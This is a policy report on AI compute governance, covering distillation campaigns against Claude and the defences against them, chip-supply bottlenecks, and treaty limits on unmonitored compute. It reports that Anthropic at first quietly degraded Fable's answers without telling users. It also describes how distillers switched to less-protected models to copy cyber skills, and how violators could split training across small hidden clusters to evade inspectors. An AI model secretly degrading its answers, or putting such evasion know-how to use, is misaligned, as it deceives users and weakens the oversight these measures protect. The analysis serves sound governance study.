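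Withdrawing access to a model reduces its usefulness as a tool roughly in proportion. A firm that can send only a tenth as many requests gets about a tenth as much work done, just as a developer that loses 90% of its chips keeps 10% of its computing power. Copying a model's abilities depends instead on whether the remaining access is enough to collect the useful answers, because a developer needs to collect each one only once. It can then train any number of models on the collection, sell it, or publish a model trained on it. If a tenth of the access is enough to gather the collection, withdrawing the other nine-tenths does little to prevent copying.

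### How much do developers copy?

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The most valuable material for distillation is the reasoning a stronger model writes out before answering, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of unauthorised distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. An exchange is roughly one request and the model's reply. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described much larger campaigns.

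| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed in February 2026 | 13 million | no figure |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February 2026 | 3.4 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | 150,000 | no figure |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
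| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |

*Anthropic's counts, which it gives as minimums.*

Anthropic had first accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators, reporting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That period overlaps with the later one, so the two totals can't be added. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at more than two million a day, or about three times the spring rate. However, Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

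Anthropic supports tighter export controls and competes with the companies it names, and outsiders can't check its counts. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that they owe their progress to distillation. Other American sources make accusations similar to Anthropic's. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. None of these sources shows how much the copied material improved the Chinese models.

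### Would a 99% cut be enough?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new defences had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Whether that is enough depends on how much a distiller needs. If it would harvest H exchanges without the defences and needs M of them, closing a share r of its access binds only when (1 − r) × H is less than M, so

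r > 1 − M/H

We can take a rough value for M from DeepSeek, which reported in January 2025 that it had taught several smaller open models to reason with about 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. If Alibaba needed the same number and every exchange counted as a sample, the defences would have to cut off about 99.5% of its access. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million exchanges, almost twice what DeepSeek used, and a 90% cut would leave 15 million.

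The required cut is smaller for a company that harvests less. On the same assumptions, it is about 97% for Moonshot and 76% for Zhipu. The defences could therefore stop a small distiller while leaving the largest one with enough access to continue.

This is only an order-of-magnitude check, because many exchanges never become training samples. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million to clean data it had already collected. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and distillers can also use a model to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A long programming session may take dozens of exchanges and yield one sample. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were also what remained after it had discarded poor answers. The result changes a lot if only some of the exchanges are usable:

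| Exchanges that become samples | Samples left after a 90% cut | Samples left after a 99% cut | Cut that leaves 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.1 million | 1.5 million | 99.5% |
| One in 10 | 1.5 million | 151,000 | 94.7% |
| One in 100 | 151,000 | 15,100 | 47% |

*Starting from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.*

The number of exchanges a company needs may also differ from 800,000. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but doesn't say how many fewer. But DeepSeek was training small models, and a company that wants to bring its best model closer to a stronger one on long programming tasks may need many more. Companies can also share the cost of collecting exchanges. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

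Anthropic measured its 90 to 99% reduction in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. They might still collect as many exchanges as before, with most of the reasoning missing. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

Even if the reduction applied to exchanges, it would slow the collection without stopping it. At its average rate from May to July, Alibaba needed about half a day to collect 800,000 exchanges. At 1% of that rate, it would need seven weeks. The delay might matter because distillers want the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 about seven weeks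 apart, so a distiller working at 1% of the old rate would finish collecting from one model as the next came out.

### What remains open

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some abilities better than others. ChinaTalk points out that it works best when the reasoning is the only part worth copying, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. A model that writes software has to show the customer its code and many of the actions it takes. Another developer can train on these and check the code by running tests. Programming is also the ability that matters most for automating AI research, so the defences may be weakest for the ability a government would most want to protect. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them.

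Distillers can also use other developers' models. If a distiller draws equally on four American companies and one of them closes 99% of its access, the distiller loses about a quarter of its supply. It can probably replace some of that by querying the other three more. OpenAI has also strengthened its defences. It reports that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If all four companies had equally good defences, distillers would have much less to gain by switching.

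Zhipu's development of GLM-5.3 shows how a developer blocked from copying one model can turn to less protected ones. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It turned instead to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which it considered less well protected. Zhipu then published GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that no earlier open-weight model had stronger cyber skills, in the judgement of the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Fable's safeguards apparently worked, but anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that Zhipu built partly by distilling other models. How much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation is unknown.

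Chip controls do little to limit the training itself. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. If each of the 800,000 samples is 10,000 tokens long and the model being trained uses 32 billion parameters for each token, one pass through the data takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a little over an hour on the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent at one foreign data centre under the November rule. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation nevertheless requires advanced chips, and this is plausible for the rest of the work. A developer needs many chips to build a model good enough to learn from the samples, and more for reinforcement learning afterwards.

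Withholding a model from the general public has a better record than partly restricting access. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. But withholding a model protects it only until someone steals its parameters, and the developer gives up most of the revenue from it. Partial defences cost revenue too. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

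### Open-weight models as the fallback

A user who loses access to the best closed models can still download the best open-weight one. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind the frontier, and that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI has estimated an average lag of about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates cover different models and tests, but together they suggest a lag of about three to seven months.

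Closing access to a new capability delays outsiders by at most about the time open models take to match it. Suppose a closed model acquires a capability in January and an open model matches it in July. If the developer withholds the closed model for a year, outsiders still wait only six months, because they can download the open model in July. If an open model already has the capability, withholding the closed one gains no time.

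The gain could be larger if new open releases also slowed. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that Anthropic says learn from closed models, so better defences might hold back the next open models too. If those models then improved at three-quarters of the frontier's pace, a six-month lag would grow to nine months after a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American work at all, which gives a rough upper limit on the lag.

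Companies may also publish less for commercial reasons. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as an online service. But Western companies are publishing more capable models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8-27B both score 20. The best Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65. The US government could restrict new American open models, but it can't directly stop a Chinese company from publishing a stronger one.

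### Restrictions on users in 2026

The widest restriction of the year began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the government was concerned about the models' advanced cyber capabilities and a reported way to bypass their safety limits. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled public access to both models worldwide, including for Americans, until the government clarified the rules.

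The worldwide shutdown lasted less than three months. On 10 September, Anthropic described Fable as its top generally accessible model. Older Claude models stayed in service during the shutdown, and Alibaba's campaign, which targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, continued into July. Withdrawing the newest models temporarily kept distillers from copying their abilities, but the models Alibaba was copying remained available.

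Restrictions by country are also hard to enforce. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, yet in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

OpenAI restricted access by function instead of by country. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access in stages. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, defenders have about that long to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Zhipu's search for a less protected model suggests that some users won't wait for an open model.

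Anthropic has also restricted the use of a public model for AI development. If a user asks Fable 5 for help training frontier language models, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic at first made Fable's answers worse without telling users, but changed this after protests.

The effect on outside research depends on how much better Fable is than Opus 4.8. If researchers are 20% less productive with Opus, Greenblatt's labour-compute formula implies their research slows by about 12%. They could lose less by switching to another company's model. The filter applies to customers, so it doesn't slow Anthropic's own research.

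## Must chip production be cut as well?

Removing installed chips sets developers back only a few months if factories keep delivering new ones as planned. The chips in use are a *stock*, and the chips that factories deliver each year are a *flow* that adds to it. Cutting the flow removes no capacity at first, because installed chips keep working, but the shortfall grows for as long as the cut lasts.

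Suppose developers have 100 units of compute and factories add 200 units a year. These are roughly the proportions of 2025, when the world's stock of compute tripled. Without a limit, developers have 300 units after one year and 500 after two. If a government halves production, they have 200 after one year and 300 after two.

| Measure | After one year | After two years | After two years, if output was due to grow |
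|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Half the installed chips removed once | 250 | 450 | 750 |
| Production halved | 200 | 300 | 450 |
| Both | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Production stopped | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Units of compute, starting from 100. In the last column, planned output rises 2.5-fold, from 200 units in the first year to 500 in the second.*

The one-off removal creates an immediate shortfall of 50 units, which never grows. Halving production creates a shortfall of 50 units after six months and, if planned output stays constant, 200 after two years. The removal puts developers three months behind their plan, while the production cut puts them six months behind after one year and a year behind after two.

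If a government cuts chip production by a fixed share and planned output keeps growing, the delay levels off. For example, if planned output grows 2.5-fold a year and the government always allows half of it, the stock of chips ends up at half its planned size, about nine months behind plan. If the government instead fixes the number of chips that factories may make each year, the delay keeps growing, as it does under a fixed cap on research compute.

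Developers can also protect their research from a production cut for some time. If a company plans to use 66% of its compute for capabilities research and would give up everything else first, halving production wouldn't reduce that research for about 13 months, assuming constant planned output. Even a complete halt would take three months to affect it. A production cut therefore takes effect too slowly for a slowdown that has to begin at once. But a slowdown meant to last for years needs one, because new chips soon make up for any that a government removes.

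Old chips stay useful for longer when compute is scarce. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that Google still fully uses AI chips that are eight years old. The median rental price of an Nvidia H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, although rents for older chips usually fall. A production cut would raise the value of existing chips further, giving owners even less reason to retire them. Chips already in production would also add to the supply. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the part of the chip that does the calculations about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so deliveries would continue for almost four months after they made the last of these parts.

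### Only the scarcest input sets output

To make an AI chip, a factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the calculations. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one chip, mostly with a TSMC process called CoWoS.

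Each finished chip needs all of these inputs, so

output = the smallest of (chips that the logic dies allow, chips that the memory allows, chips that the packaging allows)

Suppose there are enough logic dies each month for 300 chips, enough packaging for 250 and enough memory for 200, so output is 200 chips. If a government removes a quarter of the logic dies, enough remain for 225 chips, and output stays at 200. To halve output, it would have to remove half of the memory, 60% of the packaging or two-thirds of the logic dies.

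Stockpiles add to this margin. If the manufacturer has saved its 100 surplus sets of dies every month for a year, it has 1,200 sets, enough to make 200 chips a month for six months without any new dies. In general, a stockpile that covers m months of normal use lasts m / r months when a limit removes a share r of the supply the manufacturer needs.

The input that most limits chip production changes as companies expand the supply of the scarcest one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck, which it will probably remain until the end of 2027. The consultancy Cortex Advisory, citing the research firm TrendForce, expects the shortfall in TSMC's packaging to shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory is so scarce that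 customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

Logic wafers are also scarce, but AI companies can take them from other buyers. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. If a government had halved the supply of advanced wafers that year, the AI companies could probably have outbid phone makers for what was left, whereas a cut in the supply of HBM would have affected them at once.

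This will change as AI takes up more of the wafers. IFP cites an estimate that AI chips will use about 60% of TSMC's output of 3-nanometre wafers, its newest generation for AI chips, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 86%, only about a seventh of the wafers would be left to take from other customers, so a larger cut in output would reduce the number of AI chips unless another input was scarcer.

Limits on lithography machines act more slowly than any of these, because a ban on new machines leaves every installed one running. It stops chip output from growing but doesn't reduce it. Machines arrive 12 to 18 months after a company orders them, and Epoch AI puts the total delay at about two years, including the time to install them and raise the share of usable chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told a US Senate committee that chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue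 of all. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) argues that finished chips give China compute now, while the machines let it produce its own in the future.

### Why Huawei runs short of memory

Huawei shows what happens when a government cuts off one scarce input. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its estimated output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. Feith cites an older IFP estimate that puts Huawei at only 1 to 2% of American production.

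Epoch AI's figure is more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expects from China as a whole. The gap probably comes from which kinds of memory each of them counts, since only about a sixth of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use Chinese-made HBM:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 50% |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
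| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 16% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% |

*Median estimates by Epoch AI for Huawei's Ascend chips.*

China has a stockpile of HBM largely because the United States announced export limits on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. In those four weeks, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, according to SemiAnalysis. That was more than half of the 13 million stacks China obtained in total. It was enough for about 860,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, slightly more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. The whole stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips, or about two years of production at the 2025 rate. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei will use up the stockpile in 2026.

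Huawei's output of AI chips has been limited by memory rather than logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would make enough dies that year for about one million 910Cs and almost half a million older chips, but that Huawei didn't have enough memory to finish them all. It forecast that Huawei would finish 300,000 chips in 2026 using only Chinese memory, but more than five million if it had enough high-bandwidth memory for every die. A moderate cut in Huawei's supply of dies would therefore have had almost no effect on the number of chips it could finish.

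SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle memory. Epoch AI later estimated that output would nearly double, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. The two sources roughly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support, but their estimates differ because Huawei still had foreign memory left and designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. The US limits have kept Huawei's output far below what it could otherwise have been, but two years after they were announced, they have not yet reduced it below the previous year's level.

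However, the chip with the replacement memory moves only 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. Huawei designed the slower version for reading the user's request, a stage of inference that needs a lot of calculation but less data movement. It is much less suitable for generating the answer. SemiAnalysis considers slow memory unsuitable for leading language models that rely on modern reinforcement learning, where a model generates a great deal of text during training. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips may therefore do little to help develop China's best models.

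Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and on smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM would support about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could also smuggle ten times as much HBM as it gets at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11%. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* projects higher Chinese production, with enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, though this covers all Chinese chip designers.

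Memory will also matter less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Its total advantage falls from about 200-fold to 100-fold, and a larger share of it comes from Nvidia's better logic dies. SMIC can't match these dies because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. A limit on memory alone would therefore weaken after a few years, and the controls on lithography would become more important over time.

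### Do H200s for China replace better American chips?

When an input is scarce, a limit on one customer leaves more of it for the others. After the United States barred most sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, American chip designers bought more and were using nearly all of the world's supply by the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The limit reduced China's compute but probably did little to slow the growth of compute worldwide. Governments would have to cut the output of memory factories to slow worldwide growth.

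The chips Nvidia makes for China also compete for memory with chips for American customers. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 exports, a seller must certify that its exports won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. IFP worked out how the government could check this.

IFP separates chips that Nvidia already has from chips it would have to make. By March 2026, Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock. American customers seemed to have little interest in them, as sales of the H100 and H200 outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Exporting those chips would take few away from American customers, unless some of them would have bought at the price offered to China.

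New H200s are different because they use memory that could go into better chips. An H200 needs six stacks of a type of HBM of which a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs eight. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for

100,000 × 6/8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. American customers would thus lose 1.7 units of compute for every unit that China gained. Making 100,000 H200s would therefore reduce the world's new compute by about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Exports of newly made H200s would narrow the American lead but also slightly slow the growth of compute worldwide.

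All this assumes that the memory supply is fixed, and IFP describes the result as the largest possible loss. The assumption is close to right for 2026. All three HBM makers had sold their full output for the year. Samsung's planned expansion adds only about 10% to the world's capacity, mostly for a newer type of memory, and the other two makers' new factories won't reach mass production before 2027. In March, while waiting for China to approve imports, Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which is good evidence that the two compete for the same inputs.

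The calculation also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. An H200 contains one large logic die and a B200 contains two, so if wafers were the scarcest input instead, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s. American customers would then lose about 1.1 units of compute for each unit China gained.

The missing chips also wouldn't necessarily be B200s. Most of Nvidia's output in 2026 is newer models that use taller or more advanced memory stacks, so the stacks made for H200s don't fit them. Memory makers would have to change what they produce, which they plan months ahead. IFP therefore expects a long production run for China to displace more American chips than a short one. The figure of 75,000 is best read as a conversion rate for memory. As a forecast, it would probably be too high for a run of a few months.

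Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026. By IFP's conversion, they used as much memory as 187,500 B200s would have. According to Feith, China had not received any H200s as of April, so for a time those chips had used scarce memory without adding to China's compute.

### How long does production take to recover?

The effect of a production cut after it ends depends on whether factories were standing idle or were never built. Epoch AI lists typical times between the decision to add compute and its use:

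| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| Upgrading a chip factory with new machines | about 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

If a government orders existing factories to run at half capacity, they can return to full output about four months after it lifts the order. This suits a pause that should be easy to end, but it also lets a country that breaks an agreement get chips quickly. If a government instead blocks the construction of new factories for a year, output four or five years later will still be lower than planned. That reduction would come too late to slow AI in 2027, but it would suit a moratorium that has to last for decades.

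Epoch AI expects long lead times to slow the growth of compute even without any policy. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, because companies have to build data centres and eventually chip factories instead of renting machines. It calculated in 2025 that this could postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Compute growth still showed little sign of slowing that year. Companies can also build data centres much faster than the typical one to two years. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

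### The raids on German ball-bearing plants

In 1943, American and British planners tried to disable German war production by destroying one input. Correll writes that they chose ball bearings, which nearly every vehicle and aircraft needs, as a "bottleneck" target. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings. American bombers attacked the plants on 17 August, and by September their output had fallen to 35% of its earlier level, which cut Germany's total bearing production by about a third.

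The Americans lost around 60 bombers in a second attack on 14 October and, because of these losses, didn't return to Schweinfurt for four months. The bombs had destroyed buildings but left most of the heavy machinery usable, and the German armaments ministry gave repairs top priority. It moved production to other sites, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Manufacturers drew on their stocks, which had nearly run out when production began to recover. Output was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had had "any measurable effect on essential war production". A former director of the Survey's economic staff, writing in Outlook India, called the attacks "sadly useless" and recalled that German fighter production rose in early 1944.

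The planners had correctly identified an input that Germany couldn't do without, but German stocks of it outlasted the shortage. Similarly, the memory that Samsung shipped in December 2024 helped Huawei through the first two years of the American limits.

Chip production would be harder to restore than bearing production. German firms could move their surviving machines to another building and start again within months. A new chip factory takes four to five years, and its lithography machines come largely from one company, ASML. Substitutes are also poorer; Huawei's memory, for example, is slower. Governments can hold production down continuously through licences and inspections, while the bombers had to return repeatedly and took heavy losses.

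In other ways, a cut in chips is weaker than a cut in bearings. Germany was constantly losing tanks and aircraft and needed bearings to replace them, so a lasting shortage would soon have weakened its forces. AI developers lose few chips each year. If production stopped, they would still have their existing compute and could use it to look for better algorithms.

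## How much compute can an international limit leave unmonitored?

Inspectors can count new chips as they leave a handful of factories, but they would have to search for the millions already sold, and they wouldn't find them all. An international agreement can still work if the unmonitored chips are too few for the activity it forbids. Earlier sections covered how much compute a government has to remove, but for an agreement the useful number is how much it can leave unmonitored.

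### What the remaining chips could train

A training run takes

days = F / (86,400 × n × s)

where F is the run's total FLOP, n is the number of chips and s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14. Consider a run of 10^26 FLOP, at the upper end of what leading models took in 2025. It takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days, 10,000 about 290 days and 1,000 almost eight years.

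Whether 1,000 unmonitored chips are too many depends on how long a violator would keep the run going. About 7,900 chips working together could finish it in one year, and about 1,600 could finish it in five.

Better algorithms reduce F. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model within a year falls from 7,900 to 2,600 after one year and to 33 after five. At that rate, a violator with 1,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting about two years for better algorithms and then training for 11 months. This would take 2.9 years in total, compared with 7.9 if it started training immediately.

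| Unmonitored chips | Algorithms don't improve | Improve 1.5-fold a year | Improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 79 | 11 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 495 | 16 | 6.6 |

*Years until a project could finish a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if it starts at the best moment.*

If algorithms don't improve, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips makes the run take ten times as long. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, finding those chips adds only about two years, or not quite six if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year. Once most of the chips have been found, an agreement may therefore gain more from slowing algorithmic research than from finding the rest.

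The table assumes that the violator knows the best algorithms and uses its chips only for this run. A real project would also have to run experiments and might need several times as many chips. A project that copied published methods would need fewer experiments.

### Where three proposals draw the line

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher listed an open research question: which compute must governments monitor after a halt? Six months later, they and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested an answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They call the treaty's numbers their best guesses.

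The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement, because many of those are already public and nobody can recall them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted, but for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

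The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues expect models below that level not to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce on chips that nobody watches, so the draft also limits the size of unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The choice of 16 is a compromise between how fast a cluster could break the rules and how hard it is to find:

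| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's chip speed | Days to 10^24 FLOP, speed used above | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 29 | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | 289 | day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | 1,809 | year 2 |

*MIRI assumes about 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, which requires a less precise number format.*

On MIRI's assumptions, the deadline for each cluster size falls at or just before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. However, the draft's main text gives countries 120 days to find and declare everything above 16 chips, which conflicts with an appendix that allows two years for the smallest clusters.

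Owners would keep their existing chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and continue to run existing models under inspection. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to larger, monitored sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues admit that a country abandoning the agreement would still have its chips and could start training quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

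The draft also restricts research on algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must find shrinks to a third of its size each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. A sudden advance could shrink it faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years' progress in one step. A similar advance would reduce the 7,900 chips above to 1,100, perhaps before inspectors knew about it.

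The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" would allow far more unmonitored compute. In this scenario, American and Chinese policy delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies could still train and sell models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

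Plan A lets the monitored stock of chips grow and aims to hold back algorithms instead. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, explains that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute doesn't. The post itself reports Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch them to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, summarises Plan A's answer, which is to let each side disable or destroy the other's new chips, either by giving a rival the kill switches or by putting the data centres in third countries.

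Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop only the training runs above a threshold. They mention two figures from other proposals, 10^25 FLOP per run and 10^20 operations per second per cluster, but don't choose either. An expert panel would revise the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before.

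The threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which also appeared in a US reporting rule revoked in 2025, equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just under that threshold could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The threshold would therefore be far too high as a limit on what may go unmonitored, though it might be acceptable for deciding which clusters must report to a regulator.

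The pause button would rely on a global chip registry and on checks of who buys chips and where the chips are after sale. It would also use chips that stop after a set number of operations, a feature existing chips don't have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Until then, governments would have to find and inspect the chips in use, as in the other two proposals.

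### How many chips could inspectors miss?

Inspectors need to know how many chips a country has before they can tell how many are missing. Public counts are too rough for this. Epoch AI bases its count on company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press articles. Its estimate of the chips smuggled into China spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, over 160 times the 7,900 chips that could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Governments could count more accurately with manufacturers' sales records, though these become less reliable each time a chip changes hands.

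Small sites are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Large sites stand out because of their buildings, waste heat and power lines. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 draw about 11 kilowatts.

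Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. Five hundred clusters of 16 chips would have 8,000 chips in total, enough for the one-year run if the connections between clusters were fast enough. The MIRI draft treats linked clusters as one, but an agreement that relies on this rule needs a way to detect links as well as buildings.

Automatic detection of training is promising but has had few hard tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. If the errors were all false alarms and the same rate held for 1,000 legitimate data centres, inspectors would have to investigate about 50 of them. The 95% figure comes from cloud systems whose operators cooperated, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. No published study reports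 how often power data alone would raise a false alarm.

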